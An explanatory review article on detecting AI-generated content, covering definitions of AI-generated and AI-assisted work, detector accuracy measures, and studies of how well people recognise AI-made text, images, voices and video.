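# Detecting AI-generated content: how well people and software do it, and what happens when users hide the signs

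## What detecting AI-generated content means

Detecting AI-generated content means working out whether AI produced a text, image or recording, either from the item itself or from information about how it was made. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) traces research on the problem back to 2019, when the worry was machine-written fake news. Demand for detection grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Teachers now want to check essays, and editors and peer reviewers want to check manuscripts. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has also required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in most of what their systems produce. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this requirement in detail.

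Most technical work treats detection as a yes-or-no question. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) defines the task as deciding whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generated a given text. Detectors are easy to score on this task, but their answers are awkward to use because a teacher or editor usually wants to know whether AI was involved, how much it contributed, and whether that matters for what they are judging, such as whether the work is true, good, or allowed.

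### Involvement, amount and relevance

Whether AI was involved in a text is a matter of fact, though often only the writer knows it. Knowing only that AI was involved is also becoming less informative. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change text the user supplied, for instance by editing or translating it. If most use looks like that, "AI was involved" covers both a student who had a chatbot fix some commas and a student who pasted in the assignment and had the chatbot write it.

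The amount of AI involvement is harder to measure, since researchers have no agreed scale for it. In the simplest approach, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, count the words that an AI editor inserted, deleted or swapped and divide by the length of the longer version. An untouched text therefore scores 0, and they assign fully generated text a 1. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies how widely the edits spread by how strong they are, so light edits throughout a text can score the same as heavy rewriting of a few passages. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) instead measures how much information the person contributed. Its score is highest when the AI only polishes the person's text, lower when the AI writes from a summary, lower still when it writes from a title, and lowest when it is given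 only a subject.

These scales can give different results for the same essay. A student who gives a chatbot two pages of careful notes and submits the result has contributed a good deal of content but no wording. It also isn't always possible to identify which parts are the AI's. If a person writes one paragraph and an AI writes the next, each word has a clear author. But when an AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, Thai and colleagues argue that authorship is mixed throughout, even if the AI replaces every word, and that the question of which sentences are the AI's has no right answer.

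Whether AI origin matters depends on the judgement being made, and often it does not. An invented citation is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote it. The European Commission likewise says that a label showing AI origin should not influence decisions about whether content is illegal, which depend on copyright law, criminal law or whatever other rules govern the case. But rules about AI use can make origin itself the issue. A professor who allows AI proofreading but forbids AI-written essays needs to know how much AI contributed, while one who forbids all AI needs to know only whether it was used.

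### AI-generated, AI-assisted and some hard cases

Content is AI-generated if an AI system produced its wording, image or sound, regardless of who prompted it. It is AI-assisted if a person made it and an AI system then corrected, polished, translated or extended it. Provenance is the fuller history of who or what produced the content, with which tools and in which steps.

Other people draw the line elsewhere. One definition that Geng and Poibeau collected covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a spell-checked letter. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on labelling separated "fully AI-generated" content from hybrid "AI-assisted" content, according to the law firm Freshfields. The second draft dropped the distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026). The choice of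 definition also affects how detectors compare. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) sorts the definitions implicit in existing tests into those based on how a text was produced and those based on the population of texts it belongs to, and finds no detector that beats the others under all of them.

A human text that an AI has proofread is easy to classify as AI-assisted under the definition above. It is also AI-assisted under Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, the rules of Amazon's self-publishing service, and needs no disclosure. The European Commission likewise exempts grammar correction and minor polishing from marking. It is harder to limit the AI to proofreading, because a chatbot that follows the instruction "fix any mistakes" will also follow "make it more descriptive". Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning falls outside the Commission's exemption.

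An essay that a person wrote and AI translated is harder to classify, because the person chose the argument and the examples but the AI chose every word in the new language. The definition of assistance includes translation, so the essay counts as AI-assisted. Amazon, however, classes AI translations as AI-generated. The European Commission's (2026) draft guidelines from May listed AI translations among the changes that need a mark, but the final text of 20 July lists them among the exceptions. How a teacher should treat such an essay depends on the course, because in history the argument is still the student's own, while in a language class the AI has done the exercise.

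An AI draft that a person rewrites word by word is neither AI-generated, because the wording is no longer the machine's, nor AI-assisted, because no person made it first. Amazon's rule still counts a text as "AI-generated" after substantial edits. In *LLMTrace*, however, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) had people edit AI texts, then labelled the results by aligning them character by character with the AI originals. Under this research convention, a draft would contain no AI-written text if a person had replaced every word.

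Some of a draft's structure may survive editing. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, distinguish the creator of a text, who sets its content and logical order, from its editor, who controls the phrasing. They counted how often each kind of link between clauses occurs (such as elaboration, cause or attribution to a source) and scored how similar the resulting profiles were, with 1 meaning identical proportions. AI texts edited to sound human scored 0.95 against AI-generated text and 0.86 against human writing. Human texts polished by AI scored 0.92 against human writing and 0.89 against AI text. This second gap is small given how much individual texts varied, so structure points to the creator on average but much less reliably in a single case.

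The rewritten draft is therefore most honestly described as AI-drafted and reworded by a person. The purpose of the rewording also matters. Rewriting to remove the signs of AI is concealment, and Li and colleagues note that academic policies often prohibit it while treating AI polishing of a person's own text as legitimate help.

### Cues, marks and process evidence

Evidence about an item's origin comes from the item itself, from marks that its maker or the maker's software attached to it, and from the record of how it was made. These sources can conflict.

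A cue is a feature of the content that a person or program takes as a sign that AI or a human made it, such as a stock phrase or a malformed hand in a photograph. A detector is software that estimates, from the content alone, whether AI produced it. A flag is a person's or program's conclusion that an item is AI-generated.

Many cues in AI-generated text come from how a language model writes. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the ship sailed into the", the token "harbour" might get 40%, "port" 30% and "soup" almost nothing. The software then draws one token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Settings such as "temperature" control how often it draws less likely tokens. Many detectors run a finished text through a model and measure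 how predictable each token was. Watermarking biases the draw in a hidden pattern that the provider can later test for with a secret key.

Shan and colleagues compared human texts with texts from eight language models in five kinds of writing and found that the AI texts used a more varied vocabulary and spread their word choices more evenly. A simple classifier using 14 surface features told human and AI texts apart more than 90% of the time for seven of the models, but 79% of the time for the eighth, gpt-oss-120B. When AI systems edited human texts, variety rose only a little and evenness fell. AI editing therefore leaves different traces from AI generation, and a program trained to detect one may rely on the wrong features to detect the other.

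Cues also vary with writing style, whether that style comes from a person or an AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13.

Marks are added deliberately and include watermarks and Content Credentials, which are signed notes in a file's metadata that record which tool made or changed the file. The European Commission stresses that the marks required by EU law concern how content was made, not who created it. A mark can therefore link an essay to a tool without showing who used the tool or how much of the thinking was theirs.

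Process evidence shows how a piece of work was made. It includes drafts, version histories, notes and the author's ability to explain the work aloud. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses a detector at all treat it as one input alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation. Process evidence is the most direct evidence available of how much of the work AI did, because it can show who did what and when.

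### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a reader looks at 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, and flags 70 of the AI texts and 40 of the human ones. The detection rate, the share of AI items flagged, is 70%. The false positive rate, the share of human-made items flagged, is 40%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The reader correctly flagged 70 AI texts and correctly left 60 human texts unflagged, so 130 of the 200 verdicts were right, an accuracy of 65%.

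Accuracy on its own hides a good deal, as the following four readers of the same 200 texts show.

| Reader | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader above | 70% | 40% | 65% |
| A cautious reader | 35% | 5% | 65% |
| Someone who flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Someone who tosses a coin | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

The first two readers are equally accurate, but one wrongly flags 40 human writers and the other five. They differ in bias, the tendency to favour one answer. The first flagged 55% of the texts and the second 20%, when half were AI-generated. Someone who flags every text has a perfect detection rate but shows no skill at telling the two kinds apart. Chance level, the accuracy that guessing would reach, is 50% when the two kinds are equally common and changes when they are not. If 10 texts in 100 are AI-generated, someone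 who never flags anything is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-generated.

A detector usually returns a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an item is flagged. Any choice involves a trade-off between missing AI texts and wrongly flagging human ones. If three AI texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three human texts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.55 flags two AI texts and no human ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the third AI text but also flags one human text.

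AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human one. The six texts above form nine pairs of one AI and one human text. The AI text scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

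A detector can have a very high AUROC and still flag many human texts as AI. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) trained a detector on Kazakh text that reached an AUROC of 0.998. At its default threshold, it caught every AI passage from the models it had trained on, but it also flagged 7.6% of human passages and 24.4% of human excerpts cut to 50 words. A stricter threshold, set on separate human texts, lowered the rate for the short excerpts to 1.0%, but the detector then caught only 47.1% of passages from KazLLM, a Kazakh-built model it had not trained on. The 0.998 also overstates how well the detector recognizes AI writing, because the human passages were excerpts from web pages while the AI passages were complete compositions. A crude classifier using features such as punctuation and sentence length reached 0.979. Ozaman also tested a public detector trained on English,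 which scored 0.292, well below chance. It flagged 81.4% of the human passages and 52.2% of the AI passages from the same four models.

Because false accusations are harmful, researchers increasingly report the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, often 1%. Detectors can rank differently on this measure than on AUROC. Li and colleagues tested how well programs sort texts into four classes: human, AI-polished, AI-generated and humanized. A detector called DeTeCtive had a better AUROC than a standard RoBERTa classifier, 0.957 against 0.922. But at a 1% false positive rate, DeTeCtive identified 44% of texts on average across the classes, while RoBERTa identified 75%. DeTeCtive identified none of the AI-polished or AI-generated texts at that rate.

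A detector's measured accuracy depends on which texts the tester counts as AI-generated. Thai and colleagues, three of whom work for the detection company Pangram Labs, tested the company's standard detector on human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. Its accuracy was 80.7% when AI-edited texts counted as AI and 92.3% when they counted as human, with the threshold reset for each case.

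## How well people recognise AI-written text

Most people do little better than guessing when asked whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but some do far better and are almost never wrong on certain kinds of text. The near-chance result is well known. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), a news article from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, likened readers' accuracy to a coin flip. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on Amazon book reviews, summarises research showing that readers are right 50–52% of the time, that training raises this only to about 55%, and that readers of poetry do slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%.

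The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which participants, after a five-minute conversation, mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human's 77% of the time. They therefore detected the AI text 23% of the time, but their overall accuracy also depends on how often they recognised human text. Questioning a chat partner is a different task from reading a finished text, so the figure has little bearing on essays or manuscripts.

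### Tests in which readers barely beat chance

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) found that people recognised AI-written self-descriptions about as often as they would by guessing. The researchers collected self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, freelancers on Guru.com and users of the dating site OkCupid, and trained GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT, to write similar ones. In three main experiments, about 4,000 people each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and were right 50–52% of the time. Neither a bonus payment for getting at least three quarters right nor being told after each answer whether they were right made a difference. Another 600 people took part in three follow-up experiments.

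The large number of participants makes the result reliable for the texts it covers, but those texts were unusual. The Airbnb hosts' profiles were 30–60 words long and the freelancers' 60–90, and participants spent a median of 14 seconds on each. Each model had also trained on at least 28,000 real profiles of the kind it generated, so it had learned to imitate them instead of writing in the default style a chatbot uses to answer an essay question.

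In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) tested whether people can recognise AI-written news. Their 1,054 participants rated short items on a slider from "certainly machine" (scored 0) to "certainly human" (scored 1). The items were written by people or by one of six models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. The average score for every model fell between 0.44 and 0.55, and human-written items scored about the same. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the two apart.

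The study's evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the items were AI-generated. If the 2,318 judgements split the same way, only about 46 concerned human writing, so few that a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The published figures are also inconsistent, because 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is about two each, while the paper gives a minimum of five and a median of 12. The study is good evidence that participants saw no glaring difference, but it supports little beyond that.

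Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 participants judge 500 texts in ten genres, half human and half AI-generated. They analysed 7,943 judgements after discarding poor-quality ones. Participants were right about 59% of the time, clearly above chance, and leaned slightly towards answering "human". Two detection programs reached 88% accuracy on the same texts.

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Those who received no feedback during the task were right 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

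*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Of the 24 accuracy figures for text, only two were reliably above 50%. One came from 576 Hungarian readers of narrative texts, who scored 66%, and the other from people chatting with a partner they knew might be an AI.

The count of two understates readers' ability, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one of the 30 studies, two admissions raters picked out AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but under this method even a perfect score from two readers would not count as reliably above chance. This caution makes sense for judging what people in general can do, since two raters may not be typical. But it also means the count will almost always leave out small groups of skilled readers,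 however accurate they are.

### Readers who usually get it right

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure the best that people can do, so they recruited 19 students and postdocs who work with LLMs rather than ordinary readers. Even the six undergraduates had a year or two of research experience in detecting AI text. The annotators judged nearly 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, with texts by 11 models, including GPT-4o. Each worked in their native language, and their average accuracy was 87.6%.

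The results behind the average range from 50% to 100%. Annotators were right on 98–100% of Chinese question-and-answer posts, 97–98% of Chinese student essays and all 300 Russian news items. Accuracy was 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on Arabic dialect tweets. The breakdown of the tweets implies that two thirds were AI-generated, so an annotator who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%.

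The study probably overstates how well people recognise AI text, for two reasons. Most of the annotators compared texts in pairs, which is easier than judging one text at a time. Formatting also gave some of the AI texts away, because they often had bullet points and Markdown symbols (the asterisks and hash signs that chatbots use for bold type and headings), while the human texts were mostly plain blocks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference may come partly from how the human texts were collected and converted. Milička and colleagues, by contrast, stripped out formatting and cut every passage to about 100 words.

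The results also describe these particular people better than experts in general, because a single person did all the judging in 16 of the 21 tests. In the only English test, one undergraduate compared 400 pairs of peer reviews with 99.8% accuracy. Where several annotators judged the same texts, however, they agreed closely. Five people took the same Chinese test and all scored 99% or 100%, which one gifted reader could not explain.

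Readers also scored highly in a medical study, *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*. They judged 160 answers by people and 160 by AI systems, and were right 83.1% of the time. They recognised 154 of the human answers but only 112 of the AI ones, a false positive rate of about 4% and a detection rate of 70%. When they labelled an answer as AI, they were nearly always right.

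### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in so many respects at once that no single difference can explain the range of scores.

| Study | Readers | Task | AI texts by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | about 4,000 people online | single short profiles | GPT-2 and GPT-3, trained on real profiles | 50–52% |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 people, mostly university-educated Europeans | single news items, 98% of them AI-generated | six models up to GPT-4o | no reliable difference |
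| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | 500 texts in ten genres | several LLMs | about 59% |
| Milička and colleagues | 254 Czech speakers | pairs of passages of about 100 words | GPT-4o | 55.4% without feedback, 65.1% with it |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 people who work with LLMs | mostly pairs | 11 models | 87.6% on average |

Pairing is the easiest difference to quantify. A reader shown a single text has to decide how AI-like it must seem to count as AI, while a reader shown one text of each kind only has to rank them, so the share of pairs a reader gets right corresponds to a detector's AUROC. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematical model of such judgements, treats a reader's impressions of human and AI texts as two overlapping bell curves, here assumed to have equal width. Under this model, a reader who is right on 88% of pairs would be right on about 80% of single texts,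 and one who is right on 59% of single texts would be right on about 63% of pairs. Pairing therefore accounts for less than ten of the nearly thirty percentage points between Kalashnikova's readers and Wang's.

Wang and colleagues found a larger effect, with gaps of more than 20 points between single texts and pairs in Arabic and Russian. But their single Arabic texts were tweets and most of their Arabic pairs were news items, so genre may explain much of the gap. On summaries, their annotators scored 82% with pairs in Arabic and 80% with single texts in Russian.

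Who the readers were probably matters more. Jakesch and colleagues found that no demographic group did better than the rest. Age had no effect in Kalashnikova's test either, though other personal characteristics did. Practice with AI tools is an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Wang's annotators, who work with LLMs, did very well, as did the people in a study by Russell and colleagues who use LLMs daily for writing. But in a study by Milička and colleagues, how often participants said they used LLMs did not predict their accuracy.

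Using chatbots may not by itself teach people much about recognising AI text, which would reconcile these findings. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes or code sees plenty of AI text but seldom has to tell it apart from a person's. Wang's undergraduates had spent a year or more telling the two apart, with access to the right answers. This explanation is a guess, because no study here compares the two kinds of experience directly, but the effect of feedback on Milička's other participants supports it.

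Loth and colleagues found that participants who said they were more familiar with fake news tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.35). But nearly all the items were AI-generated, so anyone inclined to suspect a machine would have scored well, and the correlation may reflect suspicion as much as skill.

Genre makes a large difference, but different readers find different genres easy. Kalashnikova's participants did better on structured and factual formats than on more complex ones. Wang's annotators found news, student essays and peer reviews easy and Wikipedia articles hard, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the amount of Wikipedia in the models' training data. In an earlier test by Chein and colleagues, which Wang's paper lists, 203 online participants scored 57% on news and 78% on social media comments. News was easy for Wang's specialists but hard for ordinary readers, so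 a genre may be easy only for people who know how AI usually writes it.

Longer texts seem to be of little help to readers who do not know what to look for. Jakesch and colleagues used longer profiles in two of their experiments and saw no improvement. In one study in Ramos's review, 20 surgeons read complete manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute some of the difficulty with Arabic tweets to their shortness, and a longer text should give readers more chances to notice signs of AI writing.

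AI text does not seem to be easier to spot in languages that make up little of the models' training data. Czech speakers scored 55.4% on pairs. Wang's annotators did worse in Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese than in Chinese, English, Italian or Russian, but several of these gaps are due more to genre than to language. On Vietnamese news, for example, accuracy was 80.3%, about 30 points higher than on Vietnamese Wikipedia.

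Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text, though newer models are not always harder to detect. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 58% on GPT-2 to 50% on GPT-3. But when one of Wang's annotators judged Italian news, accuracy was 99.7% on Llama 3 405B and 100% on GPT-4o, compared with 88% on a much smaller model adapted to Italian. A model that has learned one language or genre well may be harder to detect than a stronger model writing in its usual style. Instructions to the model also affect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to avoid the differences that annotators had noticed, the same annotators' average accuracy fell to 72.5%.

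The newest generator that Loth and Milička used, GPT-4o, was released in May 2024, so their figures are for text from systems that are now more than two years old.

Scores also depend on which answers readers can choose from. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters sorted texts into five degrees of AI involvement, from purely human to purely AI-generated. They were right 19% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Of 30 purely human texts, they called 12 a mixture and 13 AI-generated, and identified only five correctly.

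In almost all these experiments, readers were told to look for AI, so people with no reason to be suspicious may do worse than the results imply. In the chat experiment in Ramos's review, participants who knew that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for those who had no warning. These figures are rough because the experiment had only 21 participants, and they may not carry over to written text, since readers can't question a page as they can a chat partner.

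### Cues that mislead

Readers' accuracy was near chance even though the AI profiles contained weak signs that they could have used better. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They marked 12.7% of the AI profiles as repetitive, against 7.1% of the human ones, and 13.6% as nonsensical, against 9.6%. Jakesch and colleagues then tried a rule that labelled a profile AI-generated if at least one in three of its raters had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, while people who had to name the source directly were right 51.7% of the time.

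To find where readers went wrong, Jakesch and colleagues estimated how much each feature raised the odds that a reader would suspect AI and how much it raised the odds that AI had written the profile.

| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to mean | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or repetition | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | a human |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI | a human |
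| Contractions such as "I'm" | a human | AI |
| First-person pronouns or mentions of family | a human | neither |

Grammatical mistakes raised the odds that a reader would suspect AI by about 5%, although profiles with mistakes had 15% lower odds of being AI-generated. The useful and misleading cues roughly cancelled out, which explains how readers could have reasons for their answers and still do about as well as chance. Readers also agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, as would be expected if they shared mistaken ideas.

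Readers tend to make the same mistakes, and Jakesch and colleagues showed that a program can exploit them. They trained programs to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and the predictions were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers then generated a large batch of new profiles, kept the fifth that the programs rated most human-looking and showed a sample to new readers. These readers judged 65.7% of the selected AI profiles to be human, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. For freelancers' profiles, the figure for the selected texts was 71%. The selection worked by favouring texts with features that readers associate with people, such as talk of family, which a language model can produce as easily as a person can.

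Even in ordinary text, without any selection, a reader can take AI writing for human more often than writing by people. One of Wang's annotators, judging tweets in Levantine Arabic, labelled 85% of GPT-4o's tweets as human but only 69% of the real ones. This was a single reader, so the result doesn't show how common the reversal is.

Quality also misleads readers. Participants in Milička's experiment found the AI passage easier to read than the human one in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to assume that the easier passage was human. Always making that assumption would have given the right answer in only about 30% of pairs. In the poetry study that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites, readers who did worse than chance also rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty. On datasets where Wang's annotators could not tell the sources apart well, they preferred the AI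 text at least two thirds of the time. People who expect good writing to be human will therefore mistake much AI writing for human work, and they are likely to suspect people who write badly of using AI.

Cues that identify AI text may stop working as models change. Readers could recognise GPT-2 and GPT-3 text by its nonsense and repetition, but Wang's annotators, who read text from newer models, noticed other differences. Human texts had more concrete names, numbers and dates, more local and religious detail, and more variety in length, structure and mood. AI texts were more uniform, and those not in English sometimes switched into another language. Readers also need to update their beliefs about AI's grammar. Among Milička's participants without feedback, those who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically were more often right, and GPT-4o's passages were largely free of errors.

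### What feedback changes

If readers fail because they hold mistaken ideas, showing them their mistakes should help. Milička and colleagues tested this with Czech texts ranging from blogs and fiction to transcribed speech. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each text and asked it to continue in the same style. Participants saw 17 pairs of passages, each pairing part of GPT-4o's continuation with part of the real one. For each pair, they said which passage read more easily, which was human, and how confident they were on a scale of one to seven. Half the participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair which passage was human. The others saw their results only at the end.

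Participants who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each successive pair of passages in the feedback group but did not rise in the other group. Nobody told participants which features to watch for.

Some of the improvement came from readers giving up mistaken assumptions about AI text. Without feedback, they expected it to be static, carefully prepared and tightly connected, like an official document. They did well when GPT-4o's passage was stiffer than the human one beside it and badly when it was livelier. With feedback, most of these differences in style stopped affecting accuracy, and readers became less likely to credit the more readable passage to a human, though they still tended to do so. Several people in the group without feedback, but none in the group with it, were wrong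 far more often than chance would explain. These people could evidently tell the two kinds of passage apart but had the labels the wrong way round, so one or two corrections might have made them good judges.

Feedback did not change readers' average confidence, which was a little over four out of seven in both groups. With feedback, readers who gave high ratings were right more often than the rest. Without it, each extra point of confidence went with about 13% lower odds of being right, and at the highest rating readers were right less than half the time.

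Readers are wrong most often when they are most confident, probably because they feel sure when a text strongly matches their idea of AI or human writing. Suppose a reader expects people to write smoothly and machines to write stiffly. Shown two equally smooth passages, the reader has to guess and is right half the time. Shown a clumsy human passage beside a fluent AI one, the reader confidently mistakes each for the other. Milička and colleagues did not measure whether readability itself drove confidence, but their results fit this account. They consider false confidence especially dangerous in teaching, where a teacher who feels certain may accuse an innocent student.

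Feedback had no such effect in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, where participants who learned after every profile whether they had been right scored 51.2%, against 50.3% for the rest. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Jakesch's participants judged, one at a time, 12 short profiles from a model trained on real profiles, so they had less to learn from and less time to learn it. Milička's participants saw a correctly labelled human passage beside an AI one each time, which makes the difference easier to see. Milička and colleagues also cite an earlier study of brief training before a test, in which only worked examples produced a significant gain. Seeing both kinds of writing, correctly labelled, seems to help.

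The gain is modest, and nobody has shown how long it lasts. Even with feedback, Milička's readers were wrong on about one pair in three, and the same skill would give roughly 61% accuracy on single texts under the model described above. They learned and were tested in one sitting on text from one language model, so what they learned may not carry over to another model's style. Tiredness also limits the benefit of practice. Loth's participants improved over their first 15–20 judgements, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they increasingly called items fake.

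## How well people recognise AI-made images, voices and video

People recognise AI-generated images, voices and video a little better than AI-generated text, but in most recent tests they are wrong on about two items in five. Much of the research concerns deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered media that imitate real people or events. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text.

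The margin of error around every average in this meta-analysis includes 50%, which is why the preprint was titled *As good as chance*. That title overstates the result, because the margin for audio, 38% to 83%, is consistent with guessing but also with fairly good detection. Margins this wide suggest that the pooled studies disagree with one another, and newer tests disagree too. The literature search ended in October 2024, so the meta-analysis does not cover the generators of 2025 and 2026.

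### Images

People's accuracy on images depends heavily on how the researchers chose them. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult photographs and Midjourney images, and users were right 54% of the time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge portraits made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and their average accuracy was 85%.

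The 85% score needs some discounting because two thirds of the portraits in the pool were AI-generated. Anyone who called every portrait AI would have scored about 67% if the portraits they saw had the same mix. The real photographs also came from a single collection, which may have looked different from the generators' usual style. Even so, the result shows that ordinary people could recognise the output of two leading image generators in mid-2025 when nobody had picked out the hardest examples.

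Recognition rates vary even more between individual images than between studies. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of pictures from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Rates for individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99% and were highest for images with obvious faults.

Images from newer generators seem to be harder to spot. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

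With some faces, people do worse than guessing. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from StyleGAN3, a type of generator older than diffusion models. Ordinary participants labelled only about 31% of the AI faces as AI-generated, and a larger share of the real ones. When a real and an AI face appeared side by side, they picked out the AI one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. One explanation is that these generators produce faces close to the average of their training faces, which makes them look familiar, and viewers take familiarity as a sign that the person exists.

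### Voices

A voice clone is a synthetic voice modelled on recordings of a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone the voices of 220 speakers for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Listeners who heard one clip at a time judged 61% of the clones and 33% of the real voices to be AI-generated.

Another 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The median listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices. Recognising a caller's voice is therefore weak evidence that the caller is real. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (2026), where 1,290 listeners compared recordings of public figures and judged a clone and the real speaker to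 be different people in 41% of responses. The experiments used different speakers and possibly different cloning systems, so the gap has no obvious single cause.

Clones are also harder to spot than synthetic voices that imitate nobody. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds, again from ElevenLabs, on groups of 50 listeners. Listeners who heard clones called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference too small to show that they could tell the two apart. Listeners who heard the generic voices called 41% of those and 81% of the real voices human.

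In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online listening game with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players flagged 71% of the fakes overall but only 61% of those from commercial services. The overall figure therefore overstates how well listeners would do against fraudsters today, who would have little reason to choose many of the systems tested. Müller works for Resemble AI, a voice company whose technology was among those tested.

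Trained voice examiners also miss AI-made speech. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. They flagged 94% of English sentences and 84% of Czech ones from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022. For recordings made with ElevenLabs in 2024, they flagged 65% of the English and 63% of the Czech.

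One examiner then processed the Czech recordings as if for a case, knowing that some might be synthetic. The usual method produces a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a recording fits the claim that a known person spoke than the claim that someone else did. Genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings scored 32.7 and 14.9, and the examiner's conclusion flagged neither. The method measures how closely a recording resembles a speaker, so a good clone can score highly. With four recordings per condition, the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

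### Video

*Is this real?* reports that accuracy in earlier tests of deepfake video ranged from 58% to 89%. Most of those tests involved altered faces, whereas current generators can produce a whole scene from a written description.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips of 8–12 seconds, half of them real. Viewers correctly flagged 79% of the clips that LTX Video had animated from a still image. They flagged 49% of the clips in which Wan VACE had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had produced from text alone. The study tested each method with only one model and six clips, so the differences could come from the method, the model or the particular clips.

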